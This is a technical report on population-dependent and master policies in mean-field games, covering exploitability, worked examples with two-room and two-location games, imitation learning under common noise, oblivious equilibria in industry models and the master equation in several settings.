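# Population-dependent policies in mean-field games: master policies, the master equation and how to compute them

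## Mean-field games, policies and equilibrium

A mean-field game models decision-making in a very large population of similar agents, where each agent responds to the distribution of the others rather than to any particular one. Researchers use such games to study crowds, road traffic, epidemics and markets, where modelling every interaction between individuals would make the problem too large to solve. Solving the game means finding an equilibrium policy, a rule for choosing actions that no single agent can improve on while everyone else follows it. Most methods find such a policy for one known starting distribution. A population-dependent policy takes the current distribution as an extra input, and a master policy is a population-dependent policy that is an equilibrium from every starting distribution.

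Two groups independently developed the theory in continuous time around 2006: the mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and the engineers Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) traces the discrete-time, finite-state version to work by Gomes and colleagues in 2010. Lions extended the mathematics in his lectures at the Collège de France and introduced the master equation, which describes an agent's equilibrium value as a function of the whole population distribution. Perrin, Laurière and colleagues (2021) coined the term "master policy", an allusion to that equation, in *Generalization in Mean Field Games by Learning Master Policies*.

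### A crowd on a grid

Pedestrians crossing a square towards an exit are a standard example. Each wants to arrive with little effort and avoid the densest patches, so each has to anticipate where the others will be. In a crowd of thousands, one person's detour barely changes the density anywhere, so a pedestrian can plan as if she had no influence on the crowd's movement. The mean-field game takes the limit of an infinite population, where one agent's change of policy has no effect on the population. As *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) explains, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent control problem once the population's behaviour is known.

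Guo and Laurière put the crowd on a grid. An agent's state x is the cell she stands in, and the cells form a finite set X. Her action a, from a finite set A, is a step to a neighbouring cell or the choice to stay put. The mean field μ gives the share of the population in each cell. It is a point in the simplex Δ(X), the set of all probability distributions over X. Two functions complete the description:

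- The transition p(x' | x, a, μ) is the probability that an agent in state x who takes action a lands in state x' when the mean field is μ. On the grid, walls block some steps and a random jolt can push the agent off course.
- The reward r(x, a, μ) is what the agent receives at that step. For the crowd it is −‖a‖ + 1[x is a target cell] − μ(x): a charge for moving, a bonus for standing at the target, and a charge for the density of the agent's own cell.

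On this grid, the mean field affects rewards but not transitions. Other models make transitions depend on it too. In Guo and Laurière's epidemic example, a healthy agent who socialises catches the infection with a probability proportional to the infected share of the population.

A state-only policy π(a | x) gives the probability of each action in each state. If the whole population uses it for one step, the mean field moves from μ to

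φ(μ, π)(x') = Σₓ Σₐ μ(x) π(a | x) p(x' | x, a, μ).

The new share of people in cell x' is the sum, over all cells and actions, of the share in each cell times the chance that people there choose the action times the chance that the action takes them to x'. Individual luck averages out in an infinite population, so the update contains no randomness. Repeating the update μₙ₊₁ = φ(μₙ, πₙ) from a starting distribution μ₀ produces the mean-field flow μ₀, μ₁, μ₂, … Perrin and colleagues write Φ(μ₀, π) for the flow that a policy π generates from μ₀.

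### Equilibrium and exploitability

Let J(μ₀, π; μ) be the expected total reward of one agent who starts from a state drawn from μ₀ and uses π while the population follows a mean-field flow μ. A policy and a flow form a Nash equilibrium for μ₀ when two conditions hold:

1. Best response: no other policy gives the agent a higher J against that flow.
2. Consistency: the flow is Φ(μ₀, π), the one that arises when everyone uses the policy.

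The conditions are circular. Suppose that the game ends at time T. To find a best response, one works backward from the terminal reward, using the Bellman equation

Vₙ(x) = maxₐ [ rₙ(x, a, μₙ) + Σₓ′ p(x' | x, a, μₙ) Vₙ₊₁(x') ],

where Vₙ(x) is the most an agent in state x can expect to collect from time n onward. This calculation needs the whole future flow. The flow, however, comes from running φ forward from μ₀, and that calculation needs the policy. Neither can go first.

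A game with two rooms has the same loop. Everyone starts in the left room and chooses once whether to stay or to move. Moving is free, and the only reward, received at the end, is minus the share of the population in the agent's final room. If everyone stays, the best response is to move, and if everyone moves, it is to stay. A computation that alternates between best response and resulting distribution therefore never settles. At the equilibrium, each agent moves with probability 1/2, both rooms end up half full, and both choices give the same reward. Perrin and colleagues point out that plain alternation converges only under strong conditions, including a strict contraction property. Practical algorithms, such as fictitious play and online mirror descent, therefore dampen the alternation. An equilibrium exists under mild assumptions. For finite states, actions and horizon, Guo and Laurière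 prove that there is at least one whenever p and r vary continuously with the mean field.

Since the equilibrium is usually unknown, nobody can measure how far a computed policy lies from it. Researchers measure exploitability instead, the most that one agent can gain by deviating when everyone else uses the policy:

E(μ₀, π) = max over π' of J(μ₀, π'; Φ(μ₀, π)) − J(μ₀, π; Φ(μ₀, π)).

The same flow appears in both terms because a lone deviator does not affect the population. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium. In the two-room game, if everyone stays, each player earns −1 and a deviator who moves earns 0, so the exploitability is 1. If everyone moves with probability 0.6, the rooms end with shares 0.4 and 0.6. The average reward is then −0.52 and a deviator can get −0.4, so the exploitability is 0.12.

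### Why the infinite game helps with finite ones

The infinite game is useful for studying real, finite populations because its equilibrium policy, given to each of N players, is approximately an equilibrium of the N-player game when N is large. Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2016) proved this for discounted games with quite general state spaces in *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost*. Their theorem, restated in terms of rewards instead of costs, guarantees that for any tolerance ε there is a population size beyond which no player can gain more than ε by switching to another state-only policy, but it does not give that size.

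Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) show in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* that in finite-horizon games the possible gain shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of players halves the bound. The bound also depends on the horizon T and on a constant L, the largest factor by which one step of the population update can multiply the distance between two mean fields. When transitions don't depend on the population, as on the grid, the update never increases this distance and the bound is of order T³/√N. When L exceeds 1, the bound grows like Lᵀ.

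That exponential growth does occur in some games. Yardim and colleagues construct a game with six states and two actions in which each player can gain an amount proportional to T by deviating from the mean-field policy, unless N is at least of order 2ᵀ. The equilibrium of the infinite game keeps the population evenly split between two sides. In a finite population, chance alone creates an imbalance of about 1/√N, which the transitions multiply each round until everyone is on one side. Ignoring constants, 20 steps require about a million players and 40 steps about a trillion. A long game in which the population strongly affects the transitions is therefore a poor candidate for the mean-field approximation, even if the population seems large.

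These theorems compare the equilibrium policy only with other state-only policies, so they do not bound how much a player could gain by observing the actual population distribution.

### What a policy reads

The simplest policy is a stationary one, π(a | x), which depends only on the agent's state x and does not change over time. It suits a population whose distribution is also constant. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a flock that keeps its overall shape while every bird moves.

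When the population distribution changes over time, an agent generally needs a time-dependent state-only policy, πₙ(a | x). Laurière and colleagues stress that this holds even if the game never ends and p and r never change, because the reward r(x, a, μₙ) for the same action in the same state can change as μₙ changes. The policy doesn't need μₙ as an input here because the flow from a known μ₀ is deterministic, so an agent who knows the time also knows the population distribution.

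That shortcut fails when the population starts from a different distribution. In the two-room game, "move right with probability 1/2, and stay if already on the right" is an equilibrium policy when everyone starts on the left. If half the population starts in each room, the same policy leaves a quarter of the population on the left and three quarters on the right, for an average reward of −0.625. An agent who deviates to finish on the left gets −0.25, so the exploitability rises from 0 to 0.375. Perrin and colleagues describe a similar case in which agents try to spread out evenly along a line, and an agent in the middle should move away from the side where most of the population is.

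A population-dependent policy π(a | x, μ) takes the mean field as an input and can tell these cases apart. Whether it also needs the time as an input depends on the horizon. In a finite-horizon game, an agent maximises the sum of the rewards rₙ up to a final time T, where the last one is a terminal reward that usually depends only on the final state and mean field. A pedestrian with two steps left may give up on an exit that she would walk to with twenty left, even with the crowd in the same place. The policy therefore depends on the time step and has the form πₙ(a | x, μ). In a discounted infinite-horizon game, the agent maximises the sum of γⁿ r(xₙ, aₙ, μₙ), where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. There is no deadline, and p and r don't change over time. Perrin and colleagues observe that the time then affects an agent's value only through the rest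 of the flow. If only one equilibrium flow starts from each mean field, the current μ determines the rest of the flow, and the policy doesn't need the time as an input.

### The master policy

Perrin and colleagues define a master policy for the discounted game as follows. Take a population-dependent policy π̃ and any starting distribution μ₀, and let the whole population use π̃:

πₙ(· | x) = π̃(· | x, μₙ),  μₙ₊₁ = φ(μₙ, πₙ).

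Running these two lines forward from μ₀ with π̃ gives a time-dependent, state-only policy and the flow it generates. The policy π̃ is a master policy if this pair is a Nash equilibrium for every μ₀ in Δ(X), or equivalently, if π̃ has zero exploitability from every starting distribution.

*Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (Wu, Lauriere and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition of a master policy to finite horizons by giving the policy a time index. It also uses the term more loosely for any population-dependent policy, although such a policy can still be a bad one.

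The two-room game has a simple master policy. An agent in room x stays if μ(x) is at most 1/2, and otherwise moves with probability 1 − 1/(2μ(x)). This probability is 1/2 when everyone starts in one room, as before, 1/3 in the fuller room when it holds three quarters of the population, and 0 when the population is evenly split. The rooms end half full in every case, so one rule replaces a separate equilibrium calculation for each starting distribution. The master value function gives the value that an agent obtains under such equilibria, as a function of her own state and the current mean field.

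### Q-functions, neural networks and common noise

Few games have a formula like that, and most algorithms for computing policies rely on a Q-function. For a given policy and flow, Qₙ(x, a) is the expected total reward from time n onward for an agent that is in state x, takes action a at time n and then follows the policy. It equals the immediate reward plus the expected Q-value of the next state and action, so an algorithm can estimate it from samples of play. An agent that knows the Q-function of the best policy only needs to pick the action with the highest value.

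For state-only policies, a table can hold these numbers. A ten-by-ten grid with nine actions needs 900 entries per time step. Once the mean field is also an input, no table can list the continuum of possible distributions. Wu and colleagues therefore train a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights, that takes the time, state, mean field and action and returns an estimate of Q. This function approximation gives estimates even for distributions that never occurred in training, but the method doesn't guarantee that they are right.

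So far all the randomness has been individual, such as one pedestrian stumbling, and its effects cancel out across the population. Common noise affects everyone at once, as a sudden storm or the closure of an exit would. *Continuous-time q-learning for mean-field control with common noise, part-I* (2026) explains that individual noise affects only one agent's state, whereas common noise makes agents interact through the distribution of the population conditional on the shock. The mean-field flow becomes random, so time no longer determines the distribution, even from a known start. In the experiments of *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026), each sequence of shocks produces its own sequence of mean fields. The paper compares a "vanilla" policy, which depends on time and ignores the fluctuations, with an "adaptive" one that takes the current distribution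 as input. The adaptive policy can respond differently to each distribution that the shocks might have produced at a given time, while the vanilla policy must prescribe the same behaviour for all of them.

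## Deciding whether a policy needs to see the population

If a policy takes the mean field as an input, a neural network has to replace the table of action values, and someone has to measure the distribution before an agent can act on it. In many games a state-only policy does just as well, and one can often identify these games in advance.

### When the time is enough

A policy needs the population as an input only if an agent cannot work out the current mean field from what she already knows. If the initial distribution μ₀ is known and there is no common noise, she can work it out from the time alone. As in the definition of a master policy, running a population-dependent policy π̃ forward from μ₀ gives a policy πₙ(a | x) that depends only on the state and the time. Agents take the same actions with the same probabilities under both policies, so the flow and the rewards are the same.

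A deviator also gains nothing from observing the population. When the population flow is fixed, her rewards and transitions change over time in a known way, so her best action depends only on her state and the time. Therefore, if π̃ is an equilibrium from μ₀, its state-only copy is one too, even against deviators who can see the whole population.

At a stationary equilibrium, the population distribution doesn't change over time, so the policy doesn't need time as an input either. *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* (Benjamin and Abate, 2026) adds the condition that the initial distribution must be known and fixed in advance. A policy computed for the stationary distribution comes with no guarantee if the population starts from a different one.

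The test fails if the initial distribution is unknown, if common noise makes the flow random, or if something outside the model disturbs the population. Perrin and colleagues give the example of an evacuation plan that causes unforeseen congestion because people's starting positions differ from those in the model. The same can happen during the evacuation if a blocked corridor diverts part of the crowd from the computed flow. In both cases, a time-dependent policy keeps prescribing the actions computed for the original flow.

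| Situation | Inputs that suffice |
|---|---|
| Population starts at a stationary equilibrium and stays there | own state |
| Known start, no common noise | own state and time |
| Unknown start or a one-off disturbance | own state and mean field |
| Common noise | own state, mean field and any lasting condition behind the shocks |

In a finite-horizon game, the policies in the last two rows also need the time, because the deadline matters.

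### An unknown start is a kind of common noise

Wibault, Forkel and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games*, remark that a policy needs the mean field only when there is common noise. But Perrin and colleagues developed master policies for games without common noise because they wanted one policy for many starting distributions.

The disagreement disappears in the formal model of Wibault and colleagues. They draw the initial mean field at random and, for convenience, include this draw in the first common shock, so an uncertain start counts as common noise that occurs once, at time 0. The remark is correct under that convention. It would be wrong as a claim about every game without later shocks, since the two-room game has none and still needs different policies for different starts.

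An agent has less to remember when only the population's starting distribution μ₀ is uncertain than when shocks are repeated. If nothing random happens to the population after time 0, an agent who learns μ₀ once can use a policy πₙ(a | x, μ₀), which needs no further information about the population. With a shock at every step, she would need the whole record of shocks, and even two possible shocks per step give more than a million possible records after 20 steps. She can use the current mean field instead of that record, and it also reflects disturbances that nobody modelled.

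The mean field may still not be enough to predict what comes next. For example, a storm that has begun will probably last into the next period, so two crowds with the same distribution should behave differently if only one is in the storm. Wibault and colleagues therefore condition the policy on both the mean field and the current state of the common noise.

### A two-location game with a moving cost

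Adding a moving cost to the two-room game lets us calculate how much a state-only policy loses. A share m of the agents starts at location L and the rest start at R. Each agent may switch once, at a cost of 0.2, and then incurs a further cost equal to the share of the population at her final location.

Let m′ be the share at L after everyone has chosen. An agent who started at L gets −m′ if she stays and −0.2 − (1 − m′) if she switches. The two are equal at m′ = 0.6. Above that she prefers to switch, and below it she prefers to stay. By symmetry, an agent who started at R wants to switch only if m′ is below 0.4. The equilibrium is therefore:

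- If m is above 0.6, agents at L switch with probability 1 − 0.6/m, which brings the share at L down to 0.6. Agents at R stay.
- If m is between 0.4 and 0.6, nobody moves.
- If m is below 0.4, agents at R switch with probability 1 − 0.6/(1 − m), which brings the share at L up to 0.4. Agents at L stay.

Together these rules form a master policy. The master value function is −c(m) for a start at L and −(1 − c(m)) for a start at R, where c(m) is m clipped to the interval [0.4, 0.6].

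Solving the game only for m = 0.9 gives the policy "switch from L with probability 1/3, and stay at R". Suppose the population uses this policy when half the agents start at each location. A third of those at L leave, so L ends with a share of 1/3 and R with 2/3. Agents who started at L get −0.333 if they stay and −0.867 if they switch, or −0.511 on average. Agents who started at R get −0.667, so the population average is −0.589. A deviator would stay if she started at L, for −0.333, and switch if she started at R, for −0.533, which averages −0.433. The exploitability is the difference between the deviator's average and the population's, about 0.156.

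The same calculation for other starts gives:

| Share starting at L | Equilibrium behaviour | Exploitability of the policy computed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | leave L with probability 0.40 | 0.089 |
| 0.9 | leave L with probability 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.7 | leave L with probability 0.14 | 0.062 |
| 0.5 | nobody moves | 0.156 |
| 0.3 | leave R with probability 0.14 | 0.360 |
| 0.0 | leave R with probability 0.40 | 0.800 |

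The loss is small near the starting distribution for which the policy was computed, but severe once the crowd is on the other side, because the policy then sends people towards the congestion.

Uncertainty about the population does not always matter. "Nobody moves" is an equilibrium from every start between 0.4 and 0.6. If the population never leaves that range, a state-only policy has zero exploitability even when nobody knows m. A game that fails the test needs a population-dependent policy only if the distributions that can occur require different actions.

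Even a well-chosen state-only policy falls short when a random start or a common shock changes where the population is. Suppose a coin toss, which could represent either, puts 90% of the population at L or 90% at R. An agent who cannot see the result still learns something from her own location, because she is in the crowded one nine times out of ten. If everyone leaves their current location with probability 0.344, staying and switching have the same expected reward for an agent who knows only where she is, and the average reward is −0.6. No other state-only policy does better against this population. An agent who could see the population would leave the crowded location and stay at the quiet one, for an average reward of −0.555, which is 0.045 higher.

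### Imitators with and without the population as input

*Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* makes this kind of comparison in three simulated games. For each game, the researchers first computed an "expert" policy close to equilibrium and simulated a population that followed it under random common shocks. They then trained two imitators on the experts' states and actions, an adaptive one that takes the current mean field as input and a vanilla one that does not. Each game has two parameters. They tried five values of each and ran each of the 25 combinations five times.

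The paper measures imitation error, which is the distance between the imitator's behaviour and the expert's. It also measures the exploitability of the imitator's policy, and the reward of a single imitator in a population of experts compared with what an expert earns there. It proves that imitation error can bound the other two measures.

The smallest game has two states, and each agent is penalized by the share of the population in her own state. An agent reaches the state she chooses with probability 1 − η. With probability η, a force common to the whole population instead places her in a state drawn from a randomly distorted copy of the current distribution. A parameter α sets the strength of the distortion. When α is below 1, the force tends to move the affected agents into one state, and for larger values it stays closer to the current distribution. Both imitators were fitted to 2,000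 simulated runs of 100 expert agents. The adaptive imitator reproduced how the expert's action probabilities changed with the mean field, while the vanilla imitator learned only the average action.

The paper reports that the adaptive imitator did better at all tested settings, but only the three intermediate values of η, out of five, provide evidence on whether seeing the population helps. At η = 0 there is no common noise and the start is known, so the population flow is deterministic and a policy needs to see only the time. At η = 1 the force overrides every choice, so all policies earn the same reward and have zero exploitability.

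The beach bar game has 20 positions in a circle, with a bar at one of them, and lasts 50 steps. Agents want to be near the bar and away from crowds, and moving lowers their reward. Once more than 10% of the population is at the bar, they lose interest in it. At each step, each position has a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 of a common noise event, which can move everyone there by up to five places. The game is too large for the method that solved the two-state game, so the researchers computed the expert using neural networks and 40 rounds of fictitious play. The adaptive imitator again did better at every setting. When the researchers placed an agent at the bar and changed only the distribution around her, the expert and the adaptive imitator changed their action probabilities, but the vanilla imitator did not.

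In the night clubs game, there are two clubs on a circle, and agents want to be near a club and close to the population's average position. If a club holds more than 10% of the population, its music stops and agents head for the other club without knowing whether it is full. Common noise shifts the agents at two neighbouring positions together. The adaptive imitator had the lower imitation error here too, but the paper describes its advantage in reward among experts as "less obvious".

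The population input can matter even when it gives only a small reward advantage. When an equilibrium makes agents indifferent between several actions, a lone imitator can choose among them in the wrong proportions without losing reward. In the two-location game with m = 0.9, an agent at L who always stays there while everyone else follows the expert policy gets −0.6, the same as the experts. If everyone copied her, 90% of the population would remain at L and the exploitability would be 0.54. The paper does not explain the result in the night clubs game, but such indifference could produce it. Exploitability is more informative than the reward advantage if the whole population will use the policy.

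The comparison is also biased in favour of the adaptive imitator. The vanilla imitator copies the average behaviour of experts who could see the population, which is not necessarily best for agents who cannot. In the coin-toss example, copying the average means leaving one's location with probability 0.3, which gives an exploitability of 0.091. The state-only equilibrium leaves with probability 0.344 and has about half the exploitability, 0.045. The experiments therefore show that population-blind imitation of a population-aware expert works poorly under common noise, but they do not measure how much of the gap would be closed by a state-only policy trained for agents who cannot see the population.

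### Firms that ignore their competitors

Industrial economists have developed a method that leaves out the current population. In a standard model of an industry, which Ericson and Pakes introduced in 1995, firms enter, invest, compete and eventually exit, and each firm has a state such as the quality of its product. The usual solution is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which a firm's decision depends on its own state and its competitors' current states. The number of possible industry states grows quickly with the number of firms. With ten quality levels, there are about ten million industry states for 20 firms and more than four trillion for 100 firms.

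*Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms* (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2008) proposed an oblivious equilibrium, in which each firm decides using its own state and the long-run average state of the industry, and ignores current information about competitors. This corresponds to a stationary state-only policy in a mean-field game, and the computation it requires does not grow with the number of firms. In a separate paper, Weintraub and colleagues made the connection precise by showing that, as the market grows, oblivious equilibria approach the stationary equilibria of a model with infinitely many firms.

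Their 2008 theorem shows that, as the market becomes large, oblivious equilibria, in which firms ignore their competitors' current states, closely approximate Markov perfect equilibria if the equilibrium distribution of firm states satisfies a light-tail condition. Roughly, the condition requires that firms in very high states have little combined influence on other firms' profits, however large the market is. Without this condition, having many firms does not guarantee a close approximation. If a thousand firms each hold a thousandth of the market, their successes and failures nearly cancel out and the industry stays close to its average. But if one firm holds 30%, its failure changes conditions for all the others, and a firm that reacts only to the long-run average does not respond to that change.

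The theorem concerns the limit of a large market, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular industry is large enough. Researchers can assess a given application by computing the error bounds in the 2005 working-paper version by Weintraub and colleagues. In that version's computational experiments, the approximation was often useful for industries with hundreds of firms and sometimes for industries with only tens.

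A long-run average is little help in predicting how an industry will develop in the first few years after a policy change. For this, *Nonstationary Oblivious Equilibrium* introduces a version in which every firm knows the state of the industry in the first period but never updates that knowledge. This is the economists' counterpart of a time-dependent state-only policy with a known start, and it depends on the same averaging, which removes only randomness that is independent across firms. A recession that hits all firms at once moves the industry away from its expected path, however many firms there are.

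## Writing down the master equation

The two-location game has a simple master policy because agents choose only once. When they choose repeatedly, today's decision depends on tomorrow's value, which depends on how everyone's decisions change the population distribution. The master equation expresses this dependence. It has one form for discrete time, one for continuous time with finitely many states, and one for continuous space, which Lions introduced. Most of the mathematical literature minimises costs, but this report maximises rewards, so the signs in the equations below are reversed.

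### Discrete time

Take the discounted game and a population-dependent policy π, and write π_μ for the rule that π prescribes when the mean field is μ. An agent in state x collects r(x, a, μ) and moves to some state x', while the population moves to φ(μ, π_μ). At equilibrium, her value satisfies

V(x, μ) = maxₐ [ r(x, a, μ) + γ Σₓ′ p(x' | x, a, μ) V(x', φ(μ, π_μ)) ],

and in every state, π_μ uses only actions that attain the maximum.

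In an ordinary Bellman equation, an agent who knows the values at the next step can compare her actions one by one. In the master equation, she also needs the next mean field, which depends on what everyone chooses at μ, and their choices depend on the same comparison. Perrin and colleagues point out this mutual dependence between the current policy and the next mean field. Because of it, finding the policy requires solving a fixed-point problem at each μ, even when V is known exactly.

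With a finite horizon, the value has a time index and a terminal condition:

Vₙ(x, μ) = maxₐ [ rₙ(x, a, μ) + Σₓ′ p(x' | x, a, μ) Vₙ₊₁(x', φ(μ, πₙ,μ)) ],  V_T(x, μ) = r_T(x, μ).

One can solve this backward, one step at a time. Suppose that the two-location game has two rounds of moves. Each switch costs 0.2, and at times 0, 1 and 2 agents pay a charge equal to the share of the population at their current location. Let m be the share at L. The terminal values are V₂(L, m) = −m and V₂(R, m) = −(1 − m). At time 1 only one round remains, so agents behave as in the original game:

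V₁(L, m) = −m − c(m),  V₁(R, m) = −(1 − m) − (1 − c(m)),

where c(m) is again m clipped to [0.4, 0.6].

Now let m = 0.9 at time 0, and let m' be the share at L after the first round. An agent at L compares V₁(L, m') with V₁(R, m') − 0.2. If nobody leaves, m' is 0.9 and these values are −1.5 and −0.7, so everyone wants to leave. If everyone leaves, m' is 0 and they are −0.4 and −1.8, so everyone wants to stay. The values are equal only at m' = 0.55, so agents at L leave with probability 1 − 0.55/0.9, or about 0.39. The calculation at 0.9 therefore requires V₁ at 0.55, but we find that point only by solving the fixed-point problem, so a backward computation needs V₁ as a function of the mean field and not just its value at one point.

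The discounted game has no last round from which to start, and the same unknown function V appears on both sides. For this example with γ = 0.9, the solution is

V(L, m) = −m − 9k(m),  V(R, m) = −(1 − m) − 9(1 − k(m)),

where k(m) is m clipped to about [0.489, 0.511]. Agents leave the fuller location until its share falls to 0.511. In the finite game, the corresponding limit is 0.55 with two rounds left and 0.6 with one, because moving is less worthwhile when less time remains to enjoy the quieter location. The discounted policy uses the same limit at all times.

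### Finite states in continuous time

Cohen, Laurière and Zell (2024), in *Deep Backward and Galerkin Methods for the Finite State Master Equation*, study games in which agents can change state at any moment. An agent in state x chooses a rate λ_y for each other state y, and over a short time h she jumps there with probability of about hλ_y. Her reward per unit of time is r(x, λ) + F(x, μ), where the first part depends on her chosen rates and the second on the population. The master equation is

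∂ₜV(t, x, μ) + F(x, μ) + max_λ [ r(x, λ) + Σ_y λ_y (V(t, y, μ) − V(t, x, μ)) ] + Σ_y Σ_z μ(y) λ*_z(y) D_yzV(t, x, μ) = 0,

with V(T, x, μ) = g(x, μ), where g is the terminal reward. The sums run over jumps between different states. The terms have the following meanings:

- ∂ₜV is the rate at which the value changes with time when the agent's state and the mean field stay fixed.
- F and the maximum also appear in an ordinary Bellman equation. They combine the current reward with the expected gain from the agent's own jumps.
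- The double sum accounts for everyone else's jumps. A share μ(y) of the population is in state y and jumps to z at the rate λ*_z(y) that is best for agents there. Multiplying this flow by D_yzV gives its effect on the value of an agent in x.

D_yzV is a directional derivative. It measures how V changes when a small share h of the population moves from y to z:

D_yzV(μ) = lim [ V(μ + h(e_z − e_y)) − V(μ) ] / h as h falls to 0,

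where e_y is the distribution with everyone in state y. Cecchin and Pelino (2017), in *Convergence, Fluctuations and Large Deviations for finite state Mean Field Games*, explain why an ordinary partial derivative does not work. Increasing one share while holding the others fixed would make the total exceed 1, and V has no meaning outside the simplex. To first order, moving people from y to z has the same effect as moving them from y to x and then from x to z, so D_yz = D_yx + D_xz. With d states, d − 1 of these derivatives therefore determine the rest. If state y is empty, nobody can leave it, but the factor μ(y) is then zero and the term disappears.

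In continuous time, there is no separate fixed-point problem to solve at each μ. The population barely moves in an instant, so an agent can choose her rates from the values at the current mean field. The equation is still circular, because V determines the rates that multiply its own derivatives in the double sum.

A continuous-time version of the two-location game shows this. Suppose that jumping at rate λ costs λ²/2 per unit of time, agents pay a running charge equal to the share at their location, and there is no terminal reward. Let w(t, m) = V(t, R, m) − V(t, L, m) be the advantage of being at R. When m is above 1/2, agents at L leave at rate w and agents at R stay. Subtracting the equation for L from the equation for R gives

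∂ₜw = w²/2 − (2m − 1) + m w ∂ₘw,  w(T, m) = 0.

The share at L falls at speed m w, so the population's speed in the equation depends on the unknown function w.

Cohen and colleagues also note that the master equation, unlike the Bellman equation of an ordinary control problem, has no comparison principle. This means that increasing rewards can lower a value in a game, which can never happen in an ordinary Bellman equation. Suppose that 10% of the population starts at L in the one-round two-location game. With the moving cost of 0.2, the share at L rises to 0.4 and the agents who started there get −0.4. If moving becomes free, more people move to L, so the share rises to 0.5 and the agents who started there get −0.5. Methods for ordinary Bellman equations often rely on comparison, so Cohen and colleagues needed different convergence proofs for their algorithms.

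### Lions's equation on continuous space

In continuous space, a pedestrian can stand anywhere in the square, and μ describes the density of the crowd. Suppose her position follows dX = a dt + √2 dB, where a is her chosen velocity and B is a Brownian motion, the continuous-time limit of a random walk. She receives F(x, μ) − L(x, a) per unit time, where L is the penalty for moving.

The derivative with respect to μ has two stages. The first variation δV/δμ(μ, y) measures the effect of adding a little mass at y, with an equal amount removed elsewhere. For any other distribution ν, it satisfies

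lim [ V((1 − s)μ + sν) − V(μ) ] / s = ∫ δV/δμ(μ, y) (ν − μ)(dy) as s falls to 0.

This determines the first variation only up to an added constant, since μ and ν have the same total mass. In the finite-state case, D_yzV is the difference between the first variation's values at z and y.

On continuous space, people move gradually instead of jumping, so one also differentiates with respect to the position y:

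D_μV(μ, y) = ∇_y δV/δμ(μ, y).

D_μV measures the effect of pushing the people at y a short distance. For example, let V(μ) be the square of the population mean M. Its first variation is 2My plus a constant, so D_μV is 2M everywhere. This agrees with a direct calculation, because moving everyone by a small distance s changes M² by about 2Ms.

Without common noise, the master equation is

∂ₜV + ΔₓV + F(x, μ) + maxₐ [ a·∇ₓV − L(x, a) ] + ∫ [ a*(t, y, μ)·D_μV(t, x, μ, y) + div_y D_μV(t, x, μ, y) ] μ(dy) = 0,

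again with V(T, x, μ) = g(x, μ). The Laplacian ΔₓV is the sum of the second derivatives in x and comes from the agent's own noise. The integral replaces the double sum of the finite-state equation. People at y walk with the best velocity a*, which gives the first term in the integral, and their individual noise spreads them out, which gives the second.

Common noise adds a shock √(2β) dW to everybody's movement, where β sets its strength. The shock moves the agent and the whole population by the same displacement s, so the additional term is

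β Δ_s V(t, x + s, μ shifted by s), evaluated at s = 0.

Written out, it equals

β [ ΔₓV + 2∫ divₓ D_μV μ(dy) + ∫ div_y D_μV μ(dy) + ∬ Tr D²_μμV μ(dy) μ(dy') ].

The second term in the brackets arises because the agent and the population move together. The last term contains a second derivative with respect to the distribution, which is absent from the earlier equation because individual noise averages out. Cardaliaguet, Delarue and colleagues (2015), in *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games*, proved that a unique smooth solution exists, with or without common noise, when space is periodic and the rewards are smooth and satisfy monotonicity.

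In a discounted infinite-horizon game, −ρV replaces ∂ₜV, where ρ is the discount rate, and there is no terminal condition. V then depends only on x and μ.

Potential games allow a shortcut to the master equation. In these games, the population-dependent rewards are the first variations of a single functional of the population, so the population moves as if one planner were maximising that functional minus the costs of moving. Gao, Li and Liu (2023) explain in *Master Equations for Finite State Mean Field Games with Nonlinear Activations* that differentiating the planner's Bellman equation with respect to the population gives the master equation. In the one-round two-location game, the charge μ(x) is the derivative of μ(x)²/2. Starting from m = 0.9, a planner who minimises the sum of μ(x)²/2 over the two locations plus the moving costs leaves 0.6 of the population at L, the same share as at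 equilibrium.

This planner does not maximise the agents' average reward. To do so, she would have to count the full squares and leave only 0.55 at L, which would raise the average reward from −0.58 to −0.575. Games without a potential have no such planner, so we have to work with the master equation itself.

### Characteristics

For a single starting distribution μ₀, one can avoid derivatives with respect to μ by following the population through time. In the finite-state game, let u(t, x) be an agent's value along the equilibrium flow μ(t). The two functions solve

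du(t, x)/dt = −F(x, μ(t)) − max_λ [ r(x, λ) + Σ_y λ_y (u(t, y) − u(t, x)) ],  u(T, x) = g(x, μ(T)),

dμ(t, x)/dt = Σ_y μ(t, y) λ*ₓ(y) − μ(t, x) Σ_y λ*_y(x),  μ(0) = μ₀,

where the sums again leave out y = x. The top equation works backward from the terminal reward. The bottom one runs forward from μ₀ and balances arrivals in each state against departures. Together they are the continuous-time version of the loop between best response and consistency.

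The master equation contains this system. Let u(t, x) = V(t, x, μ(t)). Then u changes both directly with t and through μ(t), and the double sum in the master equation accounts exactly for the second effect. Along an equilibrium flow, the master equation therefore reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation for u. The equilibrium flows are the characteristics of the master equation, the curves along which a partial differential equation reduces to an ordinary one.

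Conversely, solving the forward-backward system with the population starting at μ₀ at time t₀ gives V(t₀, x, μ₀) = u(t₀, x). Cohen and colleagues define V this way. The definition is consistent over time, so restarting the system partway along the flow, from the distribution reached there, gives the same remaining values.

Characteristics are harder to compute here than for a pollutant carried by a known current, where one can follow each particle from its starting point. In a mean-field game, the population is known at the start and the reward function at the end, so tracing each curve means finding an equilibrium. Covering every μ₀ would require computing infinitely many equilibria. The construction also assigns several values to V at μ₀ if several equilibria with different values start there. *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games* (2018) notes that a well-posed master equation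 implies a unique equilibrium from each start.

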